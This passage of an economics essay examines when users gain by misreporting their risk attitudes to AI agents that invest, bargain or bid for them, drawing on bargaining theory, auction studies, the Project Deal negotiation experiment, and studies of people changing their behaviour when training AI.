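x = 0.5 + (v/0.6)(0.2 − 0.5).

| Weight Clara gives her result | Her best guess about herself | Report that makes the agent act on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
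| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

People who trust their answers more than the agent does have reason to exaggerate, and those who trust them less have reason to move towards the average. The wording of the question matters too. If the researcher asks a person for her best guess, her answer already allows for her uncertainty. So when she honestly gives 0.32, the agent corrects for that uncertainty again and acts on 0.39.

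The most direct solution is to show Clara the coefficient the agent will use, or better, the portfolio it leads to, and let her change it. She then has nothing to gain by distorting her earlier answers, and the researcher can still combine those answers with the population average in his own analysis.

If the developers only want to prevent extreme settings, they can set limits in advance instead of averaging. With limits of 0 and 1, Clara gets 0.2 by reporting 0.2. Someone who wants −0.5 gets 0, and no other report would bring the agent closer to what he wants. The agent's setting is the median of the report and the two limits. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (2016) uses the same reasoning for the temperature of a shared building, where an occupant who wants more warmth than the median can't get it by exaggerating.

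### Agents that learn from people with similar traits

Some agents use a user's traits and data about other people to infer what she wants. In *The Model Selection Curse*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) asked whether a user should be truthful with a system that sincerely tries to predict what is best for her. In their model, she can sometimes do better by lying because the system decides which traits to take into account.

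Suppose the trait is having a secure job. People with secure jobs would ideally hold 50% of their savings in shares, and people without them 40%, but nobody knows these figures. The system has a record of one earlier user of each kind. Each record has a three-in-four chance of understating the user's ideal share by 10 percentage points and a one-in-four chance of overstating it by 30. To avoid reacting to noise, the system uses job security only if the two records differ by at least 40 points. Otherwise, it sets everyone's share to the average of the two records.

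A user's answer about job security makes a difference in only one situation, when the record for a secure job is 30 points too high, at 80%, and the record for an insecure job is 10 points too low, at 30%. If her job is secure and she says so, she gets 80% in shares, which is 30 points too much. She does better to lie, because she then gets 30%, which is only 20 points too little.

Eliaz and Spiegler compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. A trait can pass the system's test because its effect looks larger in the data than it is. In this model with one trait, the problem arises only when the data are noisy and the system has a rule for dropping traits, and it disappears if positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely.

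More data doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to lie if the system keeps the same threshold. But with very large samples, a trait whose real effect is below the threshold will hardly ever pass, so lying about it gains almost nothing on average. Analysts also tend to lower the threshold as their samples grow.

With several traits, a user can benefit from lying even when the data are perfect. Eliaz and Spiegler's *On incentive-compatible estimators* (2022) gives an example with three traits, which the following numbers illustrate. Suppose someone with none of the traits should ideally hold 50% in shares. The first trait raises this by 11 points, and the second and third each lower it by 9. The system ignores any effect smaller than 10 points, so it considers only the first trait. If half the people in its data have each trait, it in effect treats every user as having half of each trait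 it ignores, which lowers everyone's allocation by 9 points. A truthful user with none of the traits gets 41%. If she claims to have the first trait, she gets 52%, which is much closer to her ideal of 50%.

Few users would know enough to do this. Eliaz and Spiegler show that a user has no reason to lie if she thinks each trait is equally likely to raise or lower the prediction and that the traits are unrelated. But a company could work out which answers benefit users and sell the advice, much as search-engine consultants do. A user could also experiment, for example by deleting the browsing history that a website uses to predict her tastes and seeing whether its suggestions improve.

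In their setting, with equal amounts of data on every combination of traits, truth-telling is safe if the system uses ordinary regression and keeps every trait. It is also safe under ridge regression, which shrinks all the estimated effects but drops none of them. Clara, by contrast, gains by exaggerating when the agent pulls her report towards the average. She can exaggerate because she reports a number, while these users can only say yes or no to each trait, such as having a secure job. Eliaz and Spiegler leave open what happens when traits can take any value.

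Developers can therefore avoid this incentive by keeping every trait they ask about, or by relying on the user's own choices. For developers who need a method that drops traits, *Should Humans Lie to Machines?* (Caner and Eliaz, 2024) gives conditions under which a popular one, Lasso, rewards truthful answers in large samples. An earlier version of the paper found that Lasso's penalty for including traits must not be too low for this to hold, so the settings that make its predictions accurate don't necessarily make it safe to answer truthfully.

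### Using small gambles to manage savings

Ana may answer a price list truthfully and still get an agent she doesn't want, because her choices between gambles worth a few dollars are a poor guide to how she wants to invest her savings. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that, under expected utility theory, extrapolating from small gambles to large ones can give badly wrong results.

His argument starts with someone who refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, however rich she is. If W is her wealth and u(W) its utility to her, refusing means that

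u(W + 11) − u(W) < u(W) − u(W − 10).

The value of an extra dollar falls as a risk-averse person gets richer. The left side is therefore at least 11 times the value of an extra dollar at W + 11, and the right side is at most 10 times its value at W − 10. So an extra dollar loses at least one eleventh of its value each time she becomes $21 richer. After 100 such steps, when she is $2,100 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. Rabin concluded that she would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum, however large.

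Hardly anyone is that cautious, yet many people refuse small bets like the first one. So their caution about small gambles can't come from the same utility of total wealth that would guide their decisions about savings.

An agent's developers have to deal with this when they interpret Ana's ten ticks. If they apply the utility formula to the prizes alone, as Holt and Laury did, the agent borrows heavily to buy shares, as in the earlier example with a coefficient of 0.33. If they apply the formula to her total wealth of $10,000, they need a coefficient of about 3,000 to explain her choice of the safer gamble in row 6, and the agent then puts about $4 in shares.

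Suppose the developers use the prizes alone but forbid borrowing, and Ana wants the agent to manage her savings with a coefficient of 2, which means holding 62.5% in shares. If she answers the price list truthfully, the agent puts everything in shares, which is about $56 a year worse for her. If she instead ticks the safer option in rows 1 to 9, and her coefficient for small gambles is 0.5, this costs her about 23 cents on average in the study. But if the agent interprets these false answers as a coefficient of 1.5, it holds 83% in shares, which is closer to what she wants, and her yearly loss falls to about $17.

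The researcher can avoid this by asking about the savings themselves. He can show Ana several portfolios, with the dollar gains and losses she might see on $10,000 in a good, an ordinary and a bad year, and let her pick one. He doesn't need to offer prizes of that size, because the agent will carry out her choice with her own money. If he also wants to measure her attitude to small gambles, he can keep the price list and promise that the agent won't use her answers to it.

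Publishing a table that converts rows of the price list into portfolios would make the consequences clear. But Ana would then probably look up the portfolio she wants and tick the rows that produce it, so the list would no longer measure her attitude to small gambles. Ellis and Huang's match rates don't show whether choices between small lotteries can guide an agent that manages savings. Two of their 13 new questions raised the stakes tenfold, but those stakes were still far smaller than a person's savings.

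### Wanting an agent unlike oneself

Ana may also want an agent that is bolder or calmer than she is at the same stakes. She might sell her shares whenever prices fall and regret it every time. Or she might enjoy taking risks but want a more cautious agent to look after her pension. In either case, t differs from θ even if the agent interprets her answers perfectly.

Her best report to a personal agent is then

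x = (cθ + st) / (c + s).

If θ is 0.5 and t is 0.2, with c = 0.45 and s = 20, she reports about 0.21. This reflects almost entirely what she wants for the agent, so the researcher learns very little about her own attitude. If the agent handles only small purchases, and s is also 0.45, she reports 0.35, halfway between θ and t. That is worse for everyone, because it describes neither her own attitude nor the one she wants the agent to have.

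Whether such a report is false depends on the question. If the question is which gamble Ana would take herself, and she ticks the one she wants the agent to take, her answer is false, even if she means no harm. If the question is how the agent should choose, the same tick is a truthful instruction. A price list with the remark "your answers will also set up your agent" leaves unclear which question she is answering, so the researcher can't fairly accuse her of lying.

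As with a shared AI, the remedy is to ask both questions and have the agent use only the answer about itself. Ana could say whether the agent should be more careful than she is, about the same or bolder, and then check the resulting portfolio. Since nobody else has a say, she does best by asking for exactly what she wants.

An agent that receives both her choices and her instruction has to decide which to follow when they conflict. Ellis and Huang gave two models both kinds of information. A respondent's choices and instruction led to different predictions in about a quarter of cases. In those cases, Claude followed the instruction 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the models' training might explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

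If Ana writes "take more risk than I do" and attaches a record of cautious choices, how much risk the agent takes may depend on which model she uses. Developers who collect both should specify that the instruction takes priority and that the choices only fill in what it leaves open. They should also tell Ana this before she answers, because otherwise she may make her choices look bolder to ensure that the agent takes enough risk.

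## When the agent bargains or competes, or when others see the report

Ana's savings agent buys funds at prices that don't depend on what she told it. If the agent has to negotiate a price with someone else, she may do better by misleading it, even if it understands her perfectly and works only for her. The earlier argument for honesty assumed that a misinformed agent chooses from the same options as a well-informed one. That assumption fails when other people, or their agents, change their offers in response to what her agent does.

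### Splitting $100

Suppose Ana and Ben can share $100 if their agents agree on a division, and get nothing otherwise. Ana's risk coefficient is 0.5, and Ben is risk neutral. Both agents use the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It picks the division that maximises the product of the two people's gains in utility, compared with having no agreement.

If Ana gets x, the product is proportional to

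x^(1−r_A) × (100 − x)^(1−r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the coefficients that the agents have for Ana and Ben, both below 1. The product is largest when (1 − r_A)/x = (1 − r_B)/(100 − x), which gives

x = 100 × (1 − r_A) / [(1 − r_A) + (1 − r_B)].

With truthful reports, Ana gets 100 × 0.5/1.5, or $33.33. If she claims to be risk neutral, she gets $50. Both sums are certain, so she prefers $50 whatever her attitude to risk.

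If the agent takes its coefficient from Holt and Laury's price list, Ana can pass as risk neutral by switching to the riskier gamble in row 5 instead of row 7. This lie costs her 6.3 cents on average and gains her $16.67. To deter her, the researcher would have to make the prizes about 265 times larger, with a top prize of about $1,000.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied this kind of misreporting. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, summarises their finding that each person does best to claim risk neutrality, whatever the other claims, and that they split the money equally. Ana does best to claim 0 because, in the formula, her share rises as r_A falls, for any r_B, and 0 is the lowest coefficient she may claim. Everyone would therefore appear risk neutral to a researcher who collected such reports.

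The result requires that the two people divide a single good that both want more of, that the division involve no risk, and that neither person claim to enjoy risk. Gómez dropped the last condition. If Ben claims to be risk neutral and Ana claims to love risk, the solution is a coin toss for the whole $100. That toss is worth only $25 to Ana, so she would have done better by telling the truth. But if Ben claimed a coefficient of 0.5, she could get $75 by claiming exactly the right taste for risk, compared with $66.67 by claiming neutrality.

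Her best report therefore depends on Ben's, and many pairs of reports are stable. These pairs can lead to any division that both people like at least as much as the coin toss. Here, that means Ana gets between $25 and $50. If one of them can commit to a claim first, that person can get the end of the range they prefer.

When there are several goods to divide, people can also lie about which ones they want. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied bargaining in which people may report any utility function that shows no taste for risk. He showed that under Nash's solution and some others, stable lies can still produce a fair division, the one a market would reach if both people had equal budgets and traded on their true preferences.

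### When it pays to look cautious

Claiming to be bold can backfire when the agreement itself is risky. Suppose Ben wants to rent Ana's camera for a job that is worth $100 to him. There is an even chance that the job will ruin the camera, which would cost her $100 to replace, and $100 is all the money she has. If the rent is p, she ends up with either 100 + p or p. With r = 0.5, the Nash solution picks the rent that maximises

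[½√(100 + p) + ½√p − √100] × (100 − p).

| Coefficient Ana reports | Lowest rent her agent would accept | Rent the agents agree on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $75.00 |
| 0.5 | $56.25 | about $77.50 |
| 1 | $61.80 | about $79.90 |

Ana now gains by exaggerating her caution. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows more generally that if an agreement could leave someone worse off than no agreement, a more cautious person needs better terms before she will accept it. A researcher who doesn't know what the agent will bargain over can't tell whether Ana would overstate or understate her caution.

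Ana's incentive to misreport also depends on which theory of utility the agent uses. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, point out that splitting $100 involves no risk, yet the standard theory makes the shares depend on attitudes to risk. They reworked the problem using Menahem Yaari's version of rank-dependent utility, in which each extra dollar is worth the same as the last. If both people are risk-averse, how risk-averse they are then has no effect on the Nash division. Ana would therefore have no reason to misstate her risk aversion to an agent built on that theory.

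Negotiations can also fail. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, models people who choose how tough to be, knowing that toughness makes a breakdown more likely. The more risk-averse person ends up with the smaller share. An agent that believes Ana is risk neutral will probably be tougher than she would like. If the lie raises her share from $33.33 to $50 but adds a probability q of getting nothing, it pays only if

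(1 − q)√50 > √33.33,

which means that q must be below about 18%.

### Agents that learn from one another

Ana can gain from a lie even if only her own agent receives it. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study users who each enter a private number, such as a production cost, into a learning agent. The agents then play the same game against each other repeatedly. Each agent minimises regret, which means that in the long run it does about as well as it could have done with any single fixed action, given what the others did. The users care about their average payoffs, calculated with their true numbers, so deciding what to enter is a game between them.

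Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a user can gain by misleading her agent even when she has a dominant strategy, an action that is best for her whatever the others do. She gains if she has enough freedom in what she can report and if truthful reports lead to a different outcome from the one she could get by committing to an action first and letting the other player respond. In one of their examples, she earns 2 by reporting truthfully. If she instead overstates how much she likes another action, her agent plays it about half the time, the other agent adapts, and her payoff approaches 3.5.

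Their clearest example has two firms that choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. If the firms report costs of x₁ and x₂, firm 1's agent ends up producing (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3. Firm 1's true profit is then

(1 + x₂ − 2x₁)(x₁ + x₂ − ½) / 9,

which is highest at x₁ = (2 − x₂)/4. If firm 2 tells the truth, firm 1's best report is 3/8. If both firms reason this way, each reports 2/5.

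| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its own agent produce too much. The other agent responds by cutting its production, and without that response the firm would only lose money. When both firms understate their costs, both earn less than if they had reported truthfully, although buyers pay a lower price. In this kind of market, truthful reports are stable only if production costs nothing or if one firm would produce nothing anyway.

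Users don't always lose out when they both lie. In games like matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, Kolumbus and Nisan found that either user can gain by lying while the other tells the truth. When both settle on their best lies, they earn exactly what they would have earned if both had been truthful.

Although none of these private numbers is a risk coefficient, the same reasoning should apply to any setting that makes an agent more or less aggressive, as long as the other agents adapt to that agent's behavior. Keeping the report secret doesn't help, because the other agents react only to what they see her agent do.

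### Auctions in which the usual advice is wrong

People who bid for themselves should bid their true value in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and bid less in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that people who instead report their values to learning agents that bid for them should report truthfully in a first-price auction but can gain by misreporting in a second-price auction.

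Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents repeatedly bid against each other in second-price auctions, where each item is worth 0.4 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben. If Ana reports 0.4, her agent always loses in the long run. If she reports 1, it soon learns to bid above 0.5. Ben's agent then loses whatever it bids, so it never learns to bid the full 0.5, and its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the winner paid about 0.27 on average, which would leave Ana a profit of about 0.13 per item.

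In the first-price format, Ben's agent has to keep bidding close to 0.5 to have a chance of winning, and the agent with the higher reported value learns to bid just above Ben's agent. The winner therefore pays roughly the loser's value, as in a second-price auction, and neither user can gain by lying. The proof covers two agents that rarely make bids that have done poorly in the past, and it assumes their pattern of bids settles down. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that the result holds without this assumption, at least for one common algorithm.

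An agent that bids badly can give its user a reason to lie even if nobody else adapts. Suppose Ana's agent enters first-price auctions and always bids the value she reports. If the item is worth $100 to her, a truthful report earns her nothing, because she pays $100 whenever she wins. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, she does best to report $50, which earns her $25 on average.

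Dube (2026) proves a general version of this in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*. With the other agents' behaviour held fixed, the most a user can gain by lying to her agent is the most it could earn her after any report, minus what it earns her after a truthful one. So honesty is best exactly when a truthful report leads the agent to the best choice that any report could lead it to.

Safety limits can therefore encourage users to misreport without making the agent more cautious. In one of Dube's examples, the best bid is half the item's true value, but a cautious developer caps bids at 40% of the reported value. The user can restore her best bid by overstating the value by a quarter. Dube proves that if a limit changes what the agent does after a truthful report, but another report would still get the user her best outcome, then honesty is no longer optimal. A fixed dollar limit avoids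 the incentive to exaggerate, but only by ruling out some bids altogether. A developer who wants to stop an agent from taking reckless risks should therefore limit the portfolio or the bid itself, instead of scaling down whatever the user asks for.

Dube also put a cap of this kind on language models from five providers. With every model, honest reports left money unclaimed and inflated reports recovered it. This shows that users could exploit such a cap, but it doesn't show that the providers' own safeguards have the same flaw.

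### What happens when people instruct language-model negotiators

Language models don't minimise regret as neatly as the algorithms in these proofs, so a lie that helps in theory may have no effect in practice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. Claude interviewed each person about prices and bargaining style, and the agents then negotiated without further human input. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

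Some people asked for friendly bargaining, while others told their agents to negotiate hard. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more. But these sellers had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style. One haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its user had asked.

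This suggests that a false asking price might influence an agent more than a false description of one's temperament. The evidence is weak because people chose their own instructions and prices, and those who asked for more may have owned better things. Anthropic also notes some tension with a 2025 study by Alex Imas, Sanjog Misra and Kevin Lee, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. Neither finding is about stated attitudes to risk.

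The choice of model made a clearer difference. In two of the four versions of the market, each person's agent was randomly assigned to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. Across all four, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated deals by the two models as equally fair. If users can't tell a good deal from a bad one, they will find it hard to learn which lies get them better deals.

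Models may also bargain too softly by default. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers, while people made strategic concessions. A user who noticed this might describe herself as bolder than she is to get an agent that bargains as she would.

### Reports that decide what people may buy

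A report can also reach a company that uses it to make decisions about the respondent. American brokers, for example, must ask a customer about her finances, experience and investment objectives before they let her trade options, which can quickly lose their whole value. Many also ask how much risk she is willing to take. A customer who wants access has a reason to exaggerate her experience and her willingness to take risks.

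In June 2021 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, ordered Robinhood to pay about $70 million for a range of failings. One was that its software had approved options trading for thousands of customers who didn't meet the firm's criteria or whose accounts showed warning signs. The software worked with little human oversight and often accepted inconsistent or nonsensical answers. Some of those customers had probably lied to get access, but others may have misread a question or clicked through without thinking. The case doesn't show how many lied and how many made mistakes, or whether any of them misstated their attitude to risk.

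Brokers can check some of these answers. European regulators tell investment firms not to rely too heavily on customers' own assessments of their knowledge and finances, and a firm can ask for a payslip or look at past trades. But it has no comparable way to check a stated attitude to risk.

If a study's price list decided access, a respondent near the cut-off could lie by changing only one row, which would cost her a few cents. If the same answer also set the agent that manages her $10,000, an agent half a point too bold would cost her about $2.50 a year, so she would lie only if access were worth more to her than that. Separating the two uses keeps the lie from affecting the agent's settings, but it also removes this added cost of lying.

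### Reports that decide what people pay

An insurer would like to know how cautious a customer is, because cautious people will pay more for the same cover. Suppose a customer has $10,000 and a 10% chance of losing half of it, so her expected loss is $500. She would pay at most $909 for full cover if her risk coefficient were 2, and at most $577 if it were 0.5. If the only insurer charged the most she would pay according to her report, a customer with a coefficient of 2 would save $332 by claiming 0.5. Competition would reduce this gain, since a rival could offer her a price closer to $500.

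Caution can also make someone cheaper to insure. In 2006, Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry found that Americans who wore seat belts and got more preventive health care were more likely to have long-term care insurance and less likely to need that care. An insurer who expected this pattern might give cautious people a discount, which would give customers a reason to exaggerate their caution.

The best-documented pricing practices of this kind use customers' behaviour instead of their stated attitudes. Some insurers have charged more to customers they expected to stay despite a price rise. Several American states have restricted this, and since January 2022 British rules have barred insurers from charging home and motor customers more to renew than they would charge them as new customers. These cases show that companies will use signs of what a customer will accept, but not that insurers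 set premiums from answers about risk tolerance or that customers lie in such answers.

### Keeping the report from others

The simplest safeguard is to store study answers where brokers, insurers and the agent can't read them. If the researcher can't pass the answers on, and Ana believes this, she has no reason to tailor them to a broker. The answers that set up her agent are harder to protect, because its behaviour reveals them. An insurer could offer the agent cover at $909, then at $850, and so on, until it accepts. Developers can make this less useful by having the agent collect quotes from several insurers before it responds to any.

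A second safeguard is to limit how the answers can be used. European data-protection law, for example, generally lets organisations use personal data only for purposes compatible with those they collected it for. But a company that supplies the agent may also sell funds, loans or insurance, and a vague purpose such as "improving our services" could cover many uses. A useful promise would name the decisions that the answers will not affect, such as prices and access to products. It would also cover anything the company infers from the answers, and bind any later owner. Ana can't check most of this herself, so the promise will affect her answers only if she trusts the company or an outside auditor.

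The third safeguard is a commitment, made before the respondent answers, about who will see the report and whether she may show it to others herself. Suppose respondents can download a certificate of their risk coefficient. In the $100 bargain, people with low coefficients would gain by showing it to the other side. Those with slightly higher coefficients would then do the same to avoid being taken for the most cautious, and eventually anyone who kept her certificate private would seem to have a high coefficient. A right to privacy that people can waive may therefore protect very few. The researcher can prevent this by not issuing individual scores in a form that others could verify.

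None of these safeguards deals with the firms that understate their costs, because those firms gain entirely from what their agents do. Developers could instead let Ana give bargaining instructions separately, such as the lowest price she will accept and how long to hold out. Better still, the agent could use her true coefficient to work out when to hold out for half of the $100. It could do this without telling Ben's agent anything false, and Ana would have less reason to mislead her own agent. But the agent would have to predict how others will respond at least as well as she can.

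## Testing whether the wish to influence changed the answers

Ana and Ben could often gain from false answers, according to the calculations so far, but real people may not notice such gains or may not want to take them. A few research teams have tested whether people choose differently when an AI learns from their choices. People usually do, but these experiments were about fairness and music, not risk.

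### People who gave up money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything, so turning down an unfair offer costs her money.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people each respond to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. About half of them learned that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, while the others heard nothing about training. The people training the AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3, but the two groups treated higher offers alike. The reported test statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations in how often people accepted unfair offers.

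People in the first experiment might have rejected unfair offers to get better ones from the AI later. A second experiment, with about 335 people, therefore added a group who knew that only other participants would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who expected to face it themselves. Both groups differed from the untrained comparison group by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

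Participants sacrificed little money. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly drawn round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was drawn, or about 0.6 cents on average. A false tick in row 5 of the price list costs Ben about three times as much.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported the same change in behaviour across five ultimatum-game experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. When they invited participants back and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often than usual. Treiman and colleagues attribute this to habit.

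The motive is less clear than the behaviour. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from Washington University in St. Louis, Kool says the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers did not ask participants for their reasons.

In the 2023 experiments, people who were training the AI saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder about training in every round, and the comparison group saw neither. A webcam may make people feel watched, and that feeling can change their choices. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports that when participants learned that a researcher would review their use of AI advice, they took less of it and got more answers wrong, although their pay depended only on being right.

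A later study suggests that merely mentioning training is not always enough to change how people behave. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let people decide whether to read how their data would train an AI. Most agreed to the training without reading the explanation, and they played like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. But they had chosen to read it, and people who care about fairness may be more curious about what an AI will learn from them, so the explanation itself may not have caused the difference.

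### Dictators who shared control of an algorithm

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) varied how much each person's choices counted. A participant called the dictator chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner. An algorithm then learned from the choices and made a 31st, which determined half of each player's earnings. The last column below covers only the decisions in which one option was better for the dictator and the other for the partner.

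| Dictators | Share of the training data from each dictator | Whose earnings the trained algorithm set | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | all | the dictator's own pair | 66% |
| 30 | all | another pair | 69% |
| 34 | half | the dictator's own pair and another | 80% |
| 29 | 1% | the dictator's own pair | 80% |

Dictators with full control were less selfish than those who supplied half of the data (p = 0.010) or 1% of it (p = 0.019). Klockmann and colleagues attribute this to responsibility, since people who share control can tell themselves that the outcome isn't really their doing. They reject a financial explanation because dictators with full control behaved much the same whether the algorithm set their own earnings or only strangers' earnings. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) drew the same conclusion in the published version.

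The evidence that money played no role is weak because each group had only about 30 dictators. The gap of 2.5 percentage points between the two full-control groups has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the experiment could have missed an effect almost as large as the effect of sharing control. The experiment also had no group without an algorithm, so it cannot show whether full control made people more generous than usual, because they wanted a generous algorithm, or shared control made them more selfish.

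In a companion study, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2021), dictators did not change their choices when they learned that the algorithm would also decide for a future pair. They became less selfish only when the algorithm might swap their payoff with their partner's. All of these dictators were already training an algorithm for their own pair, whereas the comparison group in the ultimatum games trained nothing. This difference may explain why people in the ultimatum games trained an AI for strangers at their own expense, while the dictators did not change their choices for a future pair.

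### Listeners who shaped their recommendations

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the general public's taste. Everyone heard songs drawn at random from the same pool, so the songs could not explain a difference between the groups.

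In a five-minute session, people who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. People who heard that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes used these buttons for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard that it would give more weight to listening time.

Cen and colleagues argue that participants were not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. People who expected recommendations also clicked other buttons, such as pause, more often, although nobody had told them that these clicks mattered. People who were told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than those who were told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention the buttons.

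However, the description of the algorithm changed behaviour about as much among people who expected no recommendations, even though they had little reason to steer it. Some of the extra clicking may also reflect greater interest. An extra like may be truthful, since the listener may have enjoyed the song but otherwise not bothered to click. The clearest reports of false signals come from the survey afterwards, in which some people said they ignore songs they like when using ordinary platforms, to avoid getting too many similar ones.

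None of these experiments varied whether choices between gambles would train an AI. Ellis and Huang's respondents guided an agent with such choices, but their experiment had no comparison group. We therefore still don't know how much the wish to influence an AI shifts measured risk attitudes.

### Groups that differ only in how the answers are used

A researcher could test whether the wish to influence an AI agent changes participants' answers to a price list. Each participant fills in Holt and Laury's list with the original prizes, and the researcher pays her for one random row. The agent then fills in a second list for her, with prizes twenty times larger, and she has a one-in-ten chance of receiving the winnings from one of its choices. A random draw determines whose answers the agent follows.

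| Group | How many safe choices the agent makes on the large list |
|---|---|
| Study payment only | the average of 99 earlier participants |
| Personal agent | as many as she made herself |
| Shared AI, high weight | an average in which she counts for half and the earlier participants for half |
| Shared AI, low weight | an average in which she counts for 1% and the earlier participants for 99% |

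The earlier participants answered only for study payment, so they were not trying to steer the agent. In both shared groups, the agent also fills in a large list for one of these earlier participants, so its setting matters to someone else. If an average falls between two whole numbers, the computer picks one of them at random, with odds set so that the expected result equals the average. Without this step, rounding would usually remove the effect of an answer with a weight of 1%.

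All participants read the same page, which describes all four uses, and answer the same questions about it before learning which use applies to them. Testing their understanding matters because people who skip the explanation may behave as though there were no AI. The researcher can exclude those who fail the questions, as long as he does so before the draw, since excluding people afterwards might remove more from one group than another.

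The larger prizes give people a reason to want an agent unlike themselves. Holt and Laury's students made about one more safe choice when the prizes were twenty times larger, so a typical participant would want the agent to be about one row more cautious than she is on her own list. The agent's list also matters about twice as much to her as her own, since its prizes are twenty times larger and it has a tenth of the chance of paying. By the earlier formulas, her best report is therefore about two thirds of a row too cautious if she has a personal agent or a high weight in a shared AI, but only 0.02 rows too cautious if she has a low weight.

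These figures assume that people respond fully to incentives worth a few cents. They may not, although the ultimatum-game players reacted to smaller ones. With 200 people in each group, the prizes would cost less than $8,000 on average.

Before the draw, the researcher should also ask everyone whether they would like the agent to be more careful than they are, about the same or bolder. The researcher can then check whether each person's answers moved in the direction that person wanted. The average alone could miss these distortions, since they could cancel out if half the people want a bolder agent and half want a more careful one.

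A comparison group that sees different questions would spoil the test. Suppose the people with an agent choose between portfolios for their savings, while the comparison group chooses between gambles for up to $3.85. If the first group is more cautious by one row, the cause might be the wish to influence the agent, but it might also be the larger stakes, since larger prizes alone made Holt and Laury's students that much more cautious.

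The same applies to the text around the questions. A form that mentions an AI may make people think about savings, surveillance or machines they dislike. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that in all five games studied, people who faced an AI made decisions that lowered payoffs. If only one group reads about an AI, the researcher can't separate such reactions from a wish to steer it.

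### Patterns that point to influence

A difference between the groups still needs an explanation, and four further checks can help.

One test is to make the study payment matter more. If people distort their answers to influence the agent, they should do so less when a false answer costs them more. Raising the prizes would also change their attitude to risk, so it is better to keep the prizes the same and raise the chance that the list pays. The best report to a personal agent is about 0.91 rows from the truth if the list pays one time in five, and 0.67 if it always pays.

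But people may also answer more carefully when the list is more likely to pay, as Calford and Chakraborty's subjects did when an answer was sure to count. The researcher therefore needs a payment-only group at each chance of payment, to see whether the gap between the agent group and its comparison group shrinks as that chance rises. A shrinking gap still isn't conclusive if reading about one's own agent distracts people more when little money is at stake.

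Another check is to vary the weight of the answers. If people want to influence the AI, they should distort their answers much more at a weight of one half than at 1%. Responsibility could produce a similar pattern if people answer more cautiously for an AI that they largely control. However, Klockmann and colleagues' dictators were equally selfish at one half and at 1%, and changed only when they had full control. This fits a feeling of sole responsibility better than it fits the formula.

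Giving the answers more weight may also make people pay more attention. The question about the kind of agent they want helps separate this effect from a wish to influence the agent. More attention should bring everyone's answers closer to their own attitudes, whereas a wish to influence the agent should make some answers bolder and others more cautious, depending on what each person wants.

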